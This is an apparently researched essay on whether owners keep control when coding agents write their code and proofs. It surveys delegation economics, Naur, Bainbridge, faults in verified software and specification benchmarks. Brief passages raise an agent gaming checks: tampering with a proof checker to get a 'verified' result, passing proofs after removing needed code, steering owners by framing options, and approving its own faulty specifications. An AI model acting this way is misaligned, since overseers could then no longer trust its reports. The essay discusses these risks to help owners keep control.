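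People can also reverse many software decisions. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement "contingent delegation": the agent goes ahead without approval, and the principal can stop the project later at some loss. She does so only when she would gain more than she loses, so easy reversal gives her nearly as much control as prior approval would. Restoring an old version of the code is one of the easiest kinds of reversal. But it does not improve E, and an owner who never learns that something is wrong has no reason to restore anything.

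One argument for leaving principals uninformed probably does not apply to coding agents. Close supervision discourages initiative in human subordinates, who have less reason to investigate if they expect to be overruled. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always overload its managers somewhat, because a busy manager can credibly promise to leave people alone. A coding agent presumably works just as hard on a change that its owner may reject. An owner who doesn't review the change saves time, but she loses control without gaining any extra initiative from the agent.

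The model's arithmetic is the same whether or not a coding agent has preferences, because α measures only how often the agent's choice suits the principal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that most present agents have no hidden agenda but may still be misaligned with their users. Baum and colleagues likewise replace the economists' assumption of conflicting interests with misalignment and drift in behaviour. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the model to AI systems that advise managers, and argues that a system can gain real authority by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the final sign-off. A coding agent that drafts two designs and asks the owner to choose one can gain authority in the same way.

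### Who decides what the specification omits

Aghion and Tirole assume that the parties cannot describe the options in advance, so the contract can settle only who will choose. Economists call such contracts incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. People leave gaps because they cannot foresee every circumstance, because drafting costs more than it is worth, or because no court could verify whether a condition held. They also leave some gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later and renegotiate then.

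Somebody must have authority over whatever the contract omits. A core result in this literature is that this authority should go to the party whose unwritten decisions most affect the joint outcome. The payments owner formally has it. If her specification doesn't cover what the service should do when the card network takes the money but its reply gets lost, she is entitled to decide. But in practice the agent decides while writing the code, and she may never learn that there was a decision to make.

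Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to AI objectives. A reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour, takes the place of the contract, and they argue that gaps in it are routine and largely unavoidable. In their main example, the contract pays for each box moved across a room, and a vase appears in the way. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over, while a person working under the same terms will walk around it. She reads an implied term into the contract, and she knows that if she breaks the vase she could lose money, her job or her reputation, or simply feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need systems that can draw on outside norms in this way.

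That argument dates from 2018, and the best reply is that coding agents, which learned from human work, now fill most gaps in a specification the way people normally would. Renegotiation is also easier, because a human contractor can demand more money to change the terms, while a coding agent accepts a revised specification at once. But the person in the example had two reasons to avoid the vase: a sense of what people normally expect, and the risk of losing a job or reputation. The agent clearly has the first but not the second. Training may provide a substitute for the second, but only experiments can show whether it still works when a shortcut would score better.

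Economists have found that strong rewards for measurable work draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. Paying teachers by test scores, for instance, encourages them to teach to the test. A contract is therefore sometimes better without a target that would be easy to measure. The payments owner might set no speed target, so that speed doesn't come at the expense of the failure records.

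### Knowledge that does not fit in the documents

So far, knowledge has been something the principal can acquire with effort. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the most important knowledge of a program cannot be written into its code or documents. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece of code deals with, why the code is the way it is, and how best to adapt it to a new demand. Adapting it requires seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur held that no set of rules captures such resemblances, just as none captures the resemblance between two faces.

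The main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. Group A wrote one, and group B set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, extensive design documents and personal advice from group A. But in several major proposals, group B ignored facilities that the documents discussed at length and instead suggested patches that would have ruined the design. Group A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

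Tests would not have prevented this. Naur points out that many different changes can produce correct behaviour, and that only someone with the theory can tell which ones fit the design. He calls a program dead once the team that had its theory breaks up. Such a program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone needs a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this standard the payments service may never have been alive, because its owner knows what it is for but not how the code does it. Burke (2026) notes in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* that the model behind the agent does not learn from a working session. On Naur's view, the programmer therefore has to carry the whole theory.

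One reply is that people can write the theory down. Burke contrasts Naur with Donald Knuth, whose "literate programming" combines code with an essay that explains it. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) goes further, arguing that because agents retain nothing between sessions, a program's theory has to be stored outside them, mainly in the code. This shows why it would be convenient for the theory to fit in the code, but not that it does, and group B lacked the theory even though it had good documents.

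*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Claude Code built a coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then built another from the same specification. A short document was therefore enough to produce a working program, though of a kind that language models probably know well. The result also fits Naur's advice that a new team should usually discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh. Agents make that advice much easier to follow, but it is harder to apply to a payments service, whose replacement must handle years of stored records and work with other people's software.

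The most direct challenge to Naur comes from projects taken over by new developers. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found 315 that had lost all their core developers. New core developers took over 128 of these, or 41%, and in most cases a single newcomer was enough. The researchers also surveyed 33 people who had taken over projects, and the main obstacles reported were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a program's theory is lost when its team leaves. But the survey reached only people who had succeeded, many of them already used the software, and the departed developers may still have answered questions. The study also counted a project as surviving if someone resumed substantial work on it, whether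 or not its design remained sound.

Naur's claim that nobody can rebuild a theory from documents alone is probably too strong, or at least hard to test, since Naur accepted that new teams rarely start with nothing. A more modest claim still holds: newcomers who have only the text tend to make changes that work but damage the design.

Agents may also build some of the theory for themselves. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that simple statistical probes of an agent's internal states could recover properties of the program it was editing, and even of versions it had not yet written. These properties are facts about the code, and Naur meant more than that by a theory. But if agents could rebuild an adequate theory in each session by reading the code, the service would stay alive in Naur's sense while the agents, not the owner, held the knowledge. In Aghion and Tirole's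 terms, e would be high and E low, which would weaken the owner's control over the service. Researchers have since measured how much understanding developers lose when an AI writes their code.

### Taking over a process you no longer run

Taking over again if the agents fail is harder than an owner who once knew the code may think. Bainbridge (1983) explains why in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about industrial plants and aircraft where operators had gone from controlling a process to supervising it. Sheridan's theory of supervisory control also describes this change of role.

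Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a plant may have lost the skill to run it by hand. Yet she has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. She also lacks an up-to-date sense of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get that sense, but an emergency allows no time for this.

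Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company automated a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator does, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether the computer got it right, a task Bainbridge called impossible. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, the payments service's retries could hide a failing card network by keeping charges going through until retrying no longer works.

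Bainbridge also worried that later generations of people monitoring automated plants would lack the skills of the first, who had been manual operators. Software may still be at that first stage. Willison, for example, relies on 25 years of engineering experience when directing agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, Strauch judged that these problems were still unresolved. Strauch cited an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected failures better than people who monitored an automated one.

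The best reply comes from Bainbridge's own paper, which recommends shutting a process down automatically when that is simple and cheap. Most software can be stopped, unlike an aircraft in flight, which has to be stabilised. The payments owner can restore last week's version and study the fault the next day, in code that isn't changing. She can leave monitoring to tests and alarms, as Bainbridge also advised, and ask a second agent to diagnose the fault. The emergency takeover at the centre of Bainbridge's argument therefore matters much less for most software.

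The slow loss of knowledge remains a problem. If a fault has been corrupting records for weeks, there may be no sound version to restore. If none of the agents' proposed repairs works, a person has to understand the code, and by then only the hardest faults are left. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, would require the most operator training. An owner with very reliable agents may therefore need deliberate practice at diagnosing faults, because her ordinary work will give her few chances.

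### What about managers and architects?

People who defend delegation can reasonably reply that managers and architects have long directed software they did not read. As an engineering manager, Willison would read the documentation for, say, another team's image-resizing service, try it on a few images and start building on it, and would look at the code only if there was a problem. Chief executives likewise rely on accountants without being able to do the accounts themselves. If these people were in control, we need a reason to deny that the payments owner is.

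People who have the right to decide are not always in control. Aghion and Tirole developed their model for human organisations. They give examples of boards that top executives dominate, and of executives who in turn approve whatever their divisions propose. They also mention the conglomerates of the 1960s, whose headquarters were responsible for too many units to understand or influence.

When delegation worked, the manager could call on people who understood the code. Someone on the image team had what Naur calls a theory of the resizing service, so a manager who knew little about it could learn what she needed by asking him. His job and reputation were also at stake, which brought his aims closer to hers. Baum and colleagues add that managers can check whether a subordinate sees why something matters and correct him if he doesn't, and that he has already learned much of this through training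 and time in the organisation. Such a colleague might also have warned the payments owner that a faster service would lose its failure records.

A coding agent can replace some of this. It will answer questions about the code at any hour, probably faster than most colleagues, so the owner can raise her E whenever she chooses. But an answer she can't check is only a suggestion, and Baum and colleagues caution that a conversation may not change how the agent is disposed to act. Willison observes that Claude Code has no professional reputation and cannot be accountable for its work, although it repeatedly does straightforward tasks well. A track record is a reasonable substitute for a reputation, but it applies to a particular model, and teams replace their models often. Willison also warns that each time unreviewed code turns out to be right, it becomes easier to trust the agent at the wrong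 moment.

Some of the signs that managers relied on are also no longer useful. Thorough tests and good documentation used to suggest that somebody had been careful, because they took so much work. An agent can now produce both in half an hour, and Willison now cares more about whether someone has used the software for a couple of weeks.

The comparison with managers therefore supports an owner who does not read the code but works with someone who reads and answers for it. Her position is roughly that of an architect. The comparison gives much less support to StrongDM's rule that no human reviews the code, because that rule removes the colleague managers and architects could ask.

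## Faults found in the specifications of verified software

The payments owner could go beyond passing tests by writing her contract in formal logic and accepting only code with a machine-checked proof that it meets the contract for every valid input. This is called formal verification. Researchers and a few companies have used it to build compilers, distributed databases and cryptographic libraries, and other researchers later looked for faults in this software.

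Their searches show how control through specifications works at its strictest, because the specifications were formal and experts wrote many of them. The searches mainly provide evidence about whether an owner can detect faults. They provide much less evidence about whether anyone understood the code, and none about faults that the searchers also missed.

Every proof has a trusted base, which is everything the proof takes for granted. This includes the tool that checks the proof, the compiler, the operating system, and the boundary code that passes data between the verified part and everything else. It also includes the specification, because no proof can establish that a specification matches what somebody intended.

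### Where the faults were

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They read the code and specifications, ran the systems while making the network and disk misbehave, and checked whether a fault in one system also existed in the others. They found 16 faults over more than eight months.

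| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover crashed |
| Boundary code | 11 | Verdi erased its old copy of the data before the new one was safely on disk |

Nine of the 11 boundary faults could crash or hang a server. The two specification faults did no harm to the software as it stood, but the one in IronFleet would worry the payments owner. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so a server has to recognise the duplicate and carry out the request only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the altered code still passed verification. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a small counter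 program and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a fault. They said they had known about the omission, that their definition of correct replication did not include exactly-once behaviour, and that the program running on top could filter out duplicates. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. This is a reasonable defence of a deliberate gap, but Fonseca and colleagues had not found the gap obvious at first, and another team could easily build on IronFleet without noticing it. If an agent later removed the duplicate check to simplify the code, the proof would still pass.

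### What the proofs prevented

None of the 16 faults was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree on what has happened. The proofs covered the protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol faults among 555 faults of all kinds. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems had far more features and users, while the verified ones were research prototypes. Still, it is impressive that a deliberate search found no protocol faults in the verified systems.

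They attribute this to redundancy. For verified code to break a property that its proof covers, the code must contain a fault, and the specification or the verifier must contain a matching fault that hides it. In boundary code, a single fault is enough to cause a failure. Redundancy also protects only the properties that the proof covers. Verdi's proof did not cover memory use, and one of its crashes happened when code generated from its verified source ran out of stack memory because a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

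Tests of CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, gave a similar result. Fonseca and colleagues recount that researchers tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) attributes two of CompCert's bugs to under-specification. Silva and colleagues mention one such gap, in which CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor did not limit the width of a number stored inside an instruction, although a real instruction has a fixed number of bits for it.

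Agents can now produce verified software as well. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes how Kim Morrison, who works on the proof language Lean, used about 660 Claude Code sessions between February and April 2026 to build a compression library called lean-zip. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any input under a gigabyte returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a test in which another agent attacked the library, with the theorems and documentation removed so that the agent wouldn't know about the proofs. Over about 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find that a 156-byte file could crash the program through the archive reader, which had no proofs, and it found a memory fault in Lean's own runtime, on which every Lean program depends.

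The longest record comes from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library in use since 2017. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the project found faults in its specifications twice in those nine years. Users more often found faults in the 1,800 lines of unverified C code that accompany the library's 135,000 generated lines. Bhargavan is one of the people behind HACL* and has an interest in this record looking good, but it agrees with what outsiders found elsewhere. On this evidence, an owner with a complete proof can largely stop worrying about the verified code and focus on the specification and the boundary with unverified code.

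### When the checking fails

A proof can also mislead when the prover has not actually checked it. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output at a line that reported no errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. It would then approve and build any program without a warning, even one that asserted something false. The prover crashed because the download included libraries of the wrong type for it.

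A 2026 dispute concerned proofs that had not run at all. Cryspen, also known as CE Labs, develops a cryptographic library called libcrux. Bhargavan, who works there, wrote in February that nobody had found a bug in its verified code and said the company would be interested to hear of one. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) replied with three, all in specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on secret keys:

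- One specification used the wrong rounding constant, so at the lowest setting it decompressed zero to 832 when the answer should be zero.
- Another left out a mathematical transformation that the standard requires.
- A supporting lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in a single bit.

In the first two cases, the code was right and the specification was wrong. This mismatch should have made a complete proof run fail. But the build skipped the relevant proofs by default, and the project's documentation listed the modules as verified.

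Symbolic Software was in an open dispute with Cryspen at the time, so its harsher judgements of the company deserve some caution, but readers can check the three examples themselves. *Verification Theatre*, by Symbolic Software's founder (Kobeissi 2026), later counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in verified specification and proof code. The practical lesson for the payments owner is to run the whole proof herself, or have an independent party run it, rather than rely on a page reporting that it passed.

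Even a full run depends on the proof checker. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug in its kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every proof. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to make it accept a proof of anything, but such a program would already have cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect the recommended method for checking untrusted proofs. Later that month, according to Openwall (2026), someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and an independent checker both accepted it, and tracing the error to a kernel bug took three days.

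An honest author is unlikely to come across a flaw like this by accident. Fonseca and colleagues noted that verification tools matter more if the programmer is an adversary, and an agent trained to get a "verified" result would have some of an adversary's incentives. The owner should therefore run the checker where the agent cannot interfere with it.

### Specifications that permit too much

Developers traditionally guard against a bad specification by reading it carefully, on the theory that it is short enough to get right. Goldweber and colleagues tried to test specifications more systematically, and found ten faults in six real verified systems. The developers confirmed all ten. They used three methods:

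1. An automatic check looks for postconditions that ignore the input or leave part of the output unconstrained. This led to five of the faults.

2. A tester picks a particular input and output, and tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects them as it should. This led to three faults, all in QBFT, a protocol used in blockchains.

3. A tool makes the specification slightly stricter and reruns the original proof. If the proof still passes, the code does something that the specification does not demand, and a person has to decide whether that matters. This led to the last two.

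Some of the gaps were so large that useless code could meet the specification. In an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, the specifications of the main encrypt and decrypt operations allowed each to return a single zero byte, whatever the input. The specification of a file server called daisy-nfsd allowed two of its operations to do nothing but return an error, a weakness its developers already knew about.

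The faults in QBFT's specification were harder to see because they cancelled each other out. The attacker it modelled was too weak in one respect and too strong in another. The proof of safety passed with both mistakes present, but failed when Goldweber and colleagues corrected only the first. They could then construct an attack that broke the protocol's main guarantee within the model.

Most of these faults had not yet hurt anyone. Where the automatic check found a gap, the existing code seemed to be correct, because the developers had built what they wanted without fully specifying it. Such a gap becomes more dangerous when an agent rewrites the code. Some gaps have already affected users. Goldweber and colleagues cite Notional Finance, which discovered in January 2022 that a verified contract already running on a blockchain allowed double spending. Part of the contract's specification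 was vacuous, so the proof could pass even if the code was faulty.

lean-zip's main theorem has a gap of its own. A program that copies its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it, because nothing in that theorem requires the compressed data to be smaller. The real library does compress, but this theorem is not the reason.

Looking for such gaps takes fairly little time. Goldweber and colleagues found the daisy-nfsd fault in one or two hours, starting with no knowledge of the code, though the largest systems took them days. Of the 61 stricter specifications that still passed under the third method, 13 were false alarms because they pointed to gaps that the developers had intended.

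### Certificates of weakness and strength

People can still dispute a warning from a tool like this. Silva and colleagues, whose definitions of weak and strong specifications appeared earlier, offer a tool called DafnyCert that can settle such disputes by producing a certificate anyone can recheck.

A certificate of weakness consists of a second implementation and one input. To check it, Dafny verifies the original code and the alternative against the same contract. It then confirms that the input meets the precondition, runs both programs on it, and compares the answers. A difference proves that the contract permits at least two outputs for the same input. The ladder contract described earlier, which a body of `return 0` satisfied, has such a certificate, although its benchmark had labelled the contract strong.

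A certificate of strength contains the proof described earlier, that two calls with the same input must give equal results. In symbols, for every valid input x and all outputs y and y′,

if Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′), then y = y′.

This shows that there is at most one permitted output, and the original code, which also has to pass verification, shows that there is at least one. A contradictory precondition would make the argument trivially true, so the validator adds a false statement at the end and rejects the certificate if Dafny proves it. This catches most such cases but cannot rule them all out. A user has to trust Dafny and the validator, but not the certificate's producer, which could be an AI.

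Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 small verified methods from two existing collections. The tool certified 3,570 of them automatically, and the other 340 took extra work. Overall, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak. That ratio is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because the larger collection, VeriEquivBench, deliberately includes weak specifications. But the gaps were often wide. In a sample of 431 weak specifications, replacing the whole method with one that returned default values was enough to expose 69%.

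The certificates contradicted the collections' own labels for 638 methods (16.3%). Some of these contradictions are artefacts, because VeriEquivBench gives one label to a whole file, which may contain several methods. Silva and colleagues therefore looked separately at its 1,534 files with a single method. Of the 359 specifications labelled strong there, 252 (70.2%) were weak. This mostly reflects how the collection was made. A language model wrote the specifications, and each label records which step produced the specification rather than anyone's judgement of it.

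The smaller collection, Dafny-Synthesis, is a better guide to how well people judge specifications, because human annotators labelled each of its 218 methods by whether the specification captured the task. The published counts imply that they called 185 of the specifications strong, but 19 of those, about one in ten, were weak. The methods were short and self-contained, and the annotators were looking for weak specifications. The payments owner would be reading a longer specification with other things on her mind, so she would probably miss more.

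Dafny-Synthesis also contains a strong specification that was wrong. Annotators had labelled it weak, but DafnyCert proved it strong. On inspection, it did permit exactly one answer for each input, but that answer was wrong for the task.

### Assumptions that nobody checked

A component can also fail because its specification omits something about its surroundings. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket crashed about 40 seconds after takeoff, a loss of around half a billion dollars. It carried unchanged guidance software from Ariane 4. This software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The engineers had left the conversion unprotected to save processor time, because on Ariane 4 the number could never get that large. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the conversion failed, and the error shut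 down both the guidance unit and its identical backup.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, blamed the failure on a missing contract. They argued that the limit should have been a precondition of the conversion, where anyone who reused the software would see it. A competent quality team would then have checked every caller against every precondition and found that Ariane 5 violated this one.

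Ken Garlington disagreed, arguing that Ariane was a real-time, safety-critical system whose special properties limited what contracts could do. In *Critique of Ariane 5 paper (finally!)* (1997), he described this as a specific criticism of design by contract, not a general one. The details of the accident partly support him. Checking the precondition during flight would have used processor time, which the engineers were trying to save. Checking it during testing would have helped only if somebody had run the guidance unit on Ariane 5's flight path, and nobody had. Garlington's *Rebuttal to Ariane paper* (1997) records Jézéquel's acceptance that design by contract is not sufficient by itself. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether reviewers would have noticed a written limit and acted on it.

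SP1 Hypercube is a virtual machine that produces cryptographic proofs that it ran a program correctly. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and a partner had formally verified 62 of the machine's instructions. One of them, JALR, jumps to a computed address. The official standard requires adding two numbers and then setting the last binary digit of the sum to zero, but SP1 skipped the second step. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains that the proof did not expose the bug because the theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four, which excluded every case in which the missing step would matter. The bug was found by running the standard's ordinary test suite, and Succinct fixed it.

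The assumption was stated explicitly as a precondition of the theorem, with a comment that it could be proved with a newer version of the code. This is much what Jézéquel and Meyer had asked for, but the bug remained until someone ran the tests.

Writing the assumptions down did help later. After the JALR bug came to light, Alex Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and compare them with the standard. One theorem assumed that the same flag was both 0 and 1, so it proved nothing about the code, although the code turned out to be correct. Other theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the specification for loading one. Some proofs were unfinished or missing. By Gunton's count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs.

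The agent in that audit could compare each theorem with an official standard. The payments owner has no such standard for much of her service, because what she wants exists only in her head until she writes it down.

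## Experiments on turning intent into a specification

Someone has to translate the payments owner's intent into a formal contract, which is slow. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to specify 50 beginner-level programs. The owner will therefore probably ask an AI to draft the contract as well as the code. Researchers have measured how often such drafts match the intent behind them. Fewer studies have measured whether people notice when they don't.

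### How much of the code and proof AI can already write

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, named this kind of delegation "vericoding", in which a language model receives a formal specification and writes both the code and the proof. They collected 12,504 specifications, set aside those that failed quality checks, and usually gave each model five attempts per task, showing it the verifier's error messages after each failure. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The researchers also noticed a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost detail when an AI translated them from another language, and others were incomplete when people wrote them.

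At that time, proofs were the hardest step. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that on Verina, a benchmark of 189 Lean problems, OpenAI's o3 model wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems and correct specifications for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs.

Proofs have since become much easier to delegate. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 725 of the 782 programs in a standard Dafny collection (92.7%). In Lean, AI agents proved that all 300 reference programs in a November 2026 benchmark meet their specifications, with a median proof of about 160 lines. These programs are still short and self-contained. But if this progress continues, an owner will soon be able to request both code and proof, and her control will depend on what she specifies.

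Counting accepted proofs does not measure whether a specification captures what the user intended. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that uses Dafny to solve problems stated in prose, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short Python tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so their proofs covered properties such as termination but not whether the answers were right. Vempaty and colleagues' own system always ties the proof to a separate specification, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. On a set of 687 contest problems, it succeeded end to end in 7.8% of attempts, against 5.5% for the best earlier result. An end-to-end failure can come from the specification, the code or the proof, so other researchers test the specification alone.

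### What a faithful specification accepts and rejects

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) call a formal specification faithful if S, the set of input-output pairs it allows, equals R, the set of all pairs that the owner would consider right. Nobody can list R for a realistic problem, so they sample it with four kinds of test. Their example is a function that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, and returns −1 if the number is absent.

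| Test | A faithful specification | A faulty one that fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input: the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | accepts it | demands a strictly increasing list |
| Invalid input: the list 3, 2, 3 | rejects it | checks only the list's length |
| Right output: −1 when 24 is not in the list | accepts it | allows only positions in the list |
| Wrong output: position 3 for the number 20 | rejects it | demands only that 20 is at that position |

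Some of these faults are easier to notice than others. If the postcondition rejects right answers, or the precondition lets in unsorted lists, a correct program will usually fail to verify and somebody will look into it. The other two faults don't make verification fail. A wrong program verifies if the postcondition accepts position 3, and if the precondition excludes repeated numbers, the proof passes but guarantees nothing for lists that contain them.

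### Running specifications as if they were programs

Verus-SpecGym, published in May 2026, applies these tests to 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Each trial has four steps:

1. The agent receives the problem in prose, a blank precondition and postcondition, documentation, the Verus tools and three sample tests. The samples show only behaviour that the specification should accept.

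2. It writes the two conditions, tries them on the samples and revises them, with a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes.

3. The evaluator checks the finished specification against hidden tests. For each test, it first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the case. If it can prove neither, it compiles the specification into an ordinary Rust function and runs it.

4. The specification passes only if every verdict is right.

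Compiling the specification into code that can run is new, because logical conditions are normally written for a verifier and a computer can't run them. It removes the need for an expert's reference answer or an AI judge. The hidden tests, about 230 per problem on average, are also harsher than usual. Codeforces contestants may attack each other's accepted solutions with inputs designed to break them, and the postcondition has to reject the wrong answers that successful attacks produced.

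Gemini 3.1 Pro specified 77.8% of the problems faithfully, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, often because their specifications did not compile. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had checked only that a specification accepted everything it should. About a quarter of its specifications that met this condition also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. Accepting a wrong output is a fault that can go unnoticed. For example, one problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor, and a specification allowed pairs that had one. Other specifications left out a guarantee about the inputs that was stated in the problem, or rejected valid answers because the condition had become too complicated.

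Agarwal and colleagues also found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve, in Python, 153 of 187 problems that it had specified wrongly. Models are trained on far more Python than Verus, which probably explains part of this. Even so, for those 153 problems the code captured what was asked more accurately than the specification did, which reverses the usual picture of a reliable specification keeping unreliable code in check.

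Having the same model check its own specifications helped only partly. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of the 191 faulty specifications it had written. The payments owner's prose will be much less precise than the contest problems used here, whose writers take care that every question about them has an answer.

### Two later studies in Lean

Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, examined what different methods of scoring specifications measure. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol in four configurations on 350 Lean tasks, 189 from Verina and 161 from a similar benchmark called Clever. The least demanding measure was type-checking, which requires Lean to accept the specification as well formed. Between 85% and 96% of attempts passed it on Verina, and between 69% and 90% on Clever. It is unknown how many of the specifications were faithful. Of 756 attempts on Verina, 185 passed tests of behaviour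 and 469 failed, but 357 of the failures involved errors in the testing software, and the records for the other 112 had too little detail to show a real fault.

The study's most useful result is an example that Nair and colleagues built by hand. Its postcondition accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, so it scored perfectly on both measures. But its precondition excluded every input the program had to handle, so a proof would have guaranteed nothing about those inputs. The example shows that output tests can miss this kind of fault, but not how often models make it.

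Reference specifications can be wrong too. Clever's specification for the area of a triangle has a misplaced condition, so it constrains the answer only when the base is zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it would allow an area of 999.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write every postcondition twice in *AuxSpec*. One version defines a correct answer in logic, and the other is a small program that checks an answer, so tests can run it. If the two are proved to agree on all valid inputs, the test results also apply to the logical version. Their benchmark, which has 300 proved reference programs, consists of problems from the programming site LeetCode. They also tested current models on Verina. The table gives success rates on a single attempt.

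| Model | LeetCode problems: specification | LeetCode problems: code | Verina: specification | Verina: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 93.0% | 77.8% | 57.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 80.0% | 42.1% | 16.3% |

Specifications were much harder than code on the LeetCode problems but easier than code on Verina, so specification is not always the harder task. The scoring differs, as Wang and colleagues' own benchmark also requires the runnable version and the approval of AI judges, while Verina compares a specification with a reference on test cases.

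When Wang and colleagues added test cases to the Verina prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for specifications rose from 42.1% to 85.1%. This is encouraging for the payments owner, who can give examples of right and wrong behaviour without knowing formal logic. Models have also improved quickly. Opus 5 scored 77.8% on Verina, compared with 52.3% for o3, and a fairly small open model that Wang and colleagues trained for the task reached 84.5%. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes.

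All 300 LeetCode specifications had passed the tests and the AI judges, but an expert who compared them with the problems still found errors in 21. In nine cases, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof that they agreed was valid but did not reveal the error. Reviewers also checked 100 specifications that the trained models had written and the automated checks had accepted. They confirmed 90, and in the other ten the mistake was in the definition of a valid input, as in Nair and colleagues' hand-built example.

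### Asking the person who knows

Unlike these benchmarks, the payments owner's service doesn't come with answers. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) builds a research programme around this problem. Since only the user can say whether a specification is right, Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, wants AI to turn informal requests into checkable statements and then check these with the user as efficiently as possible.

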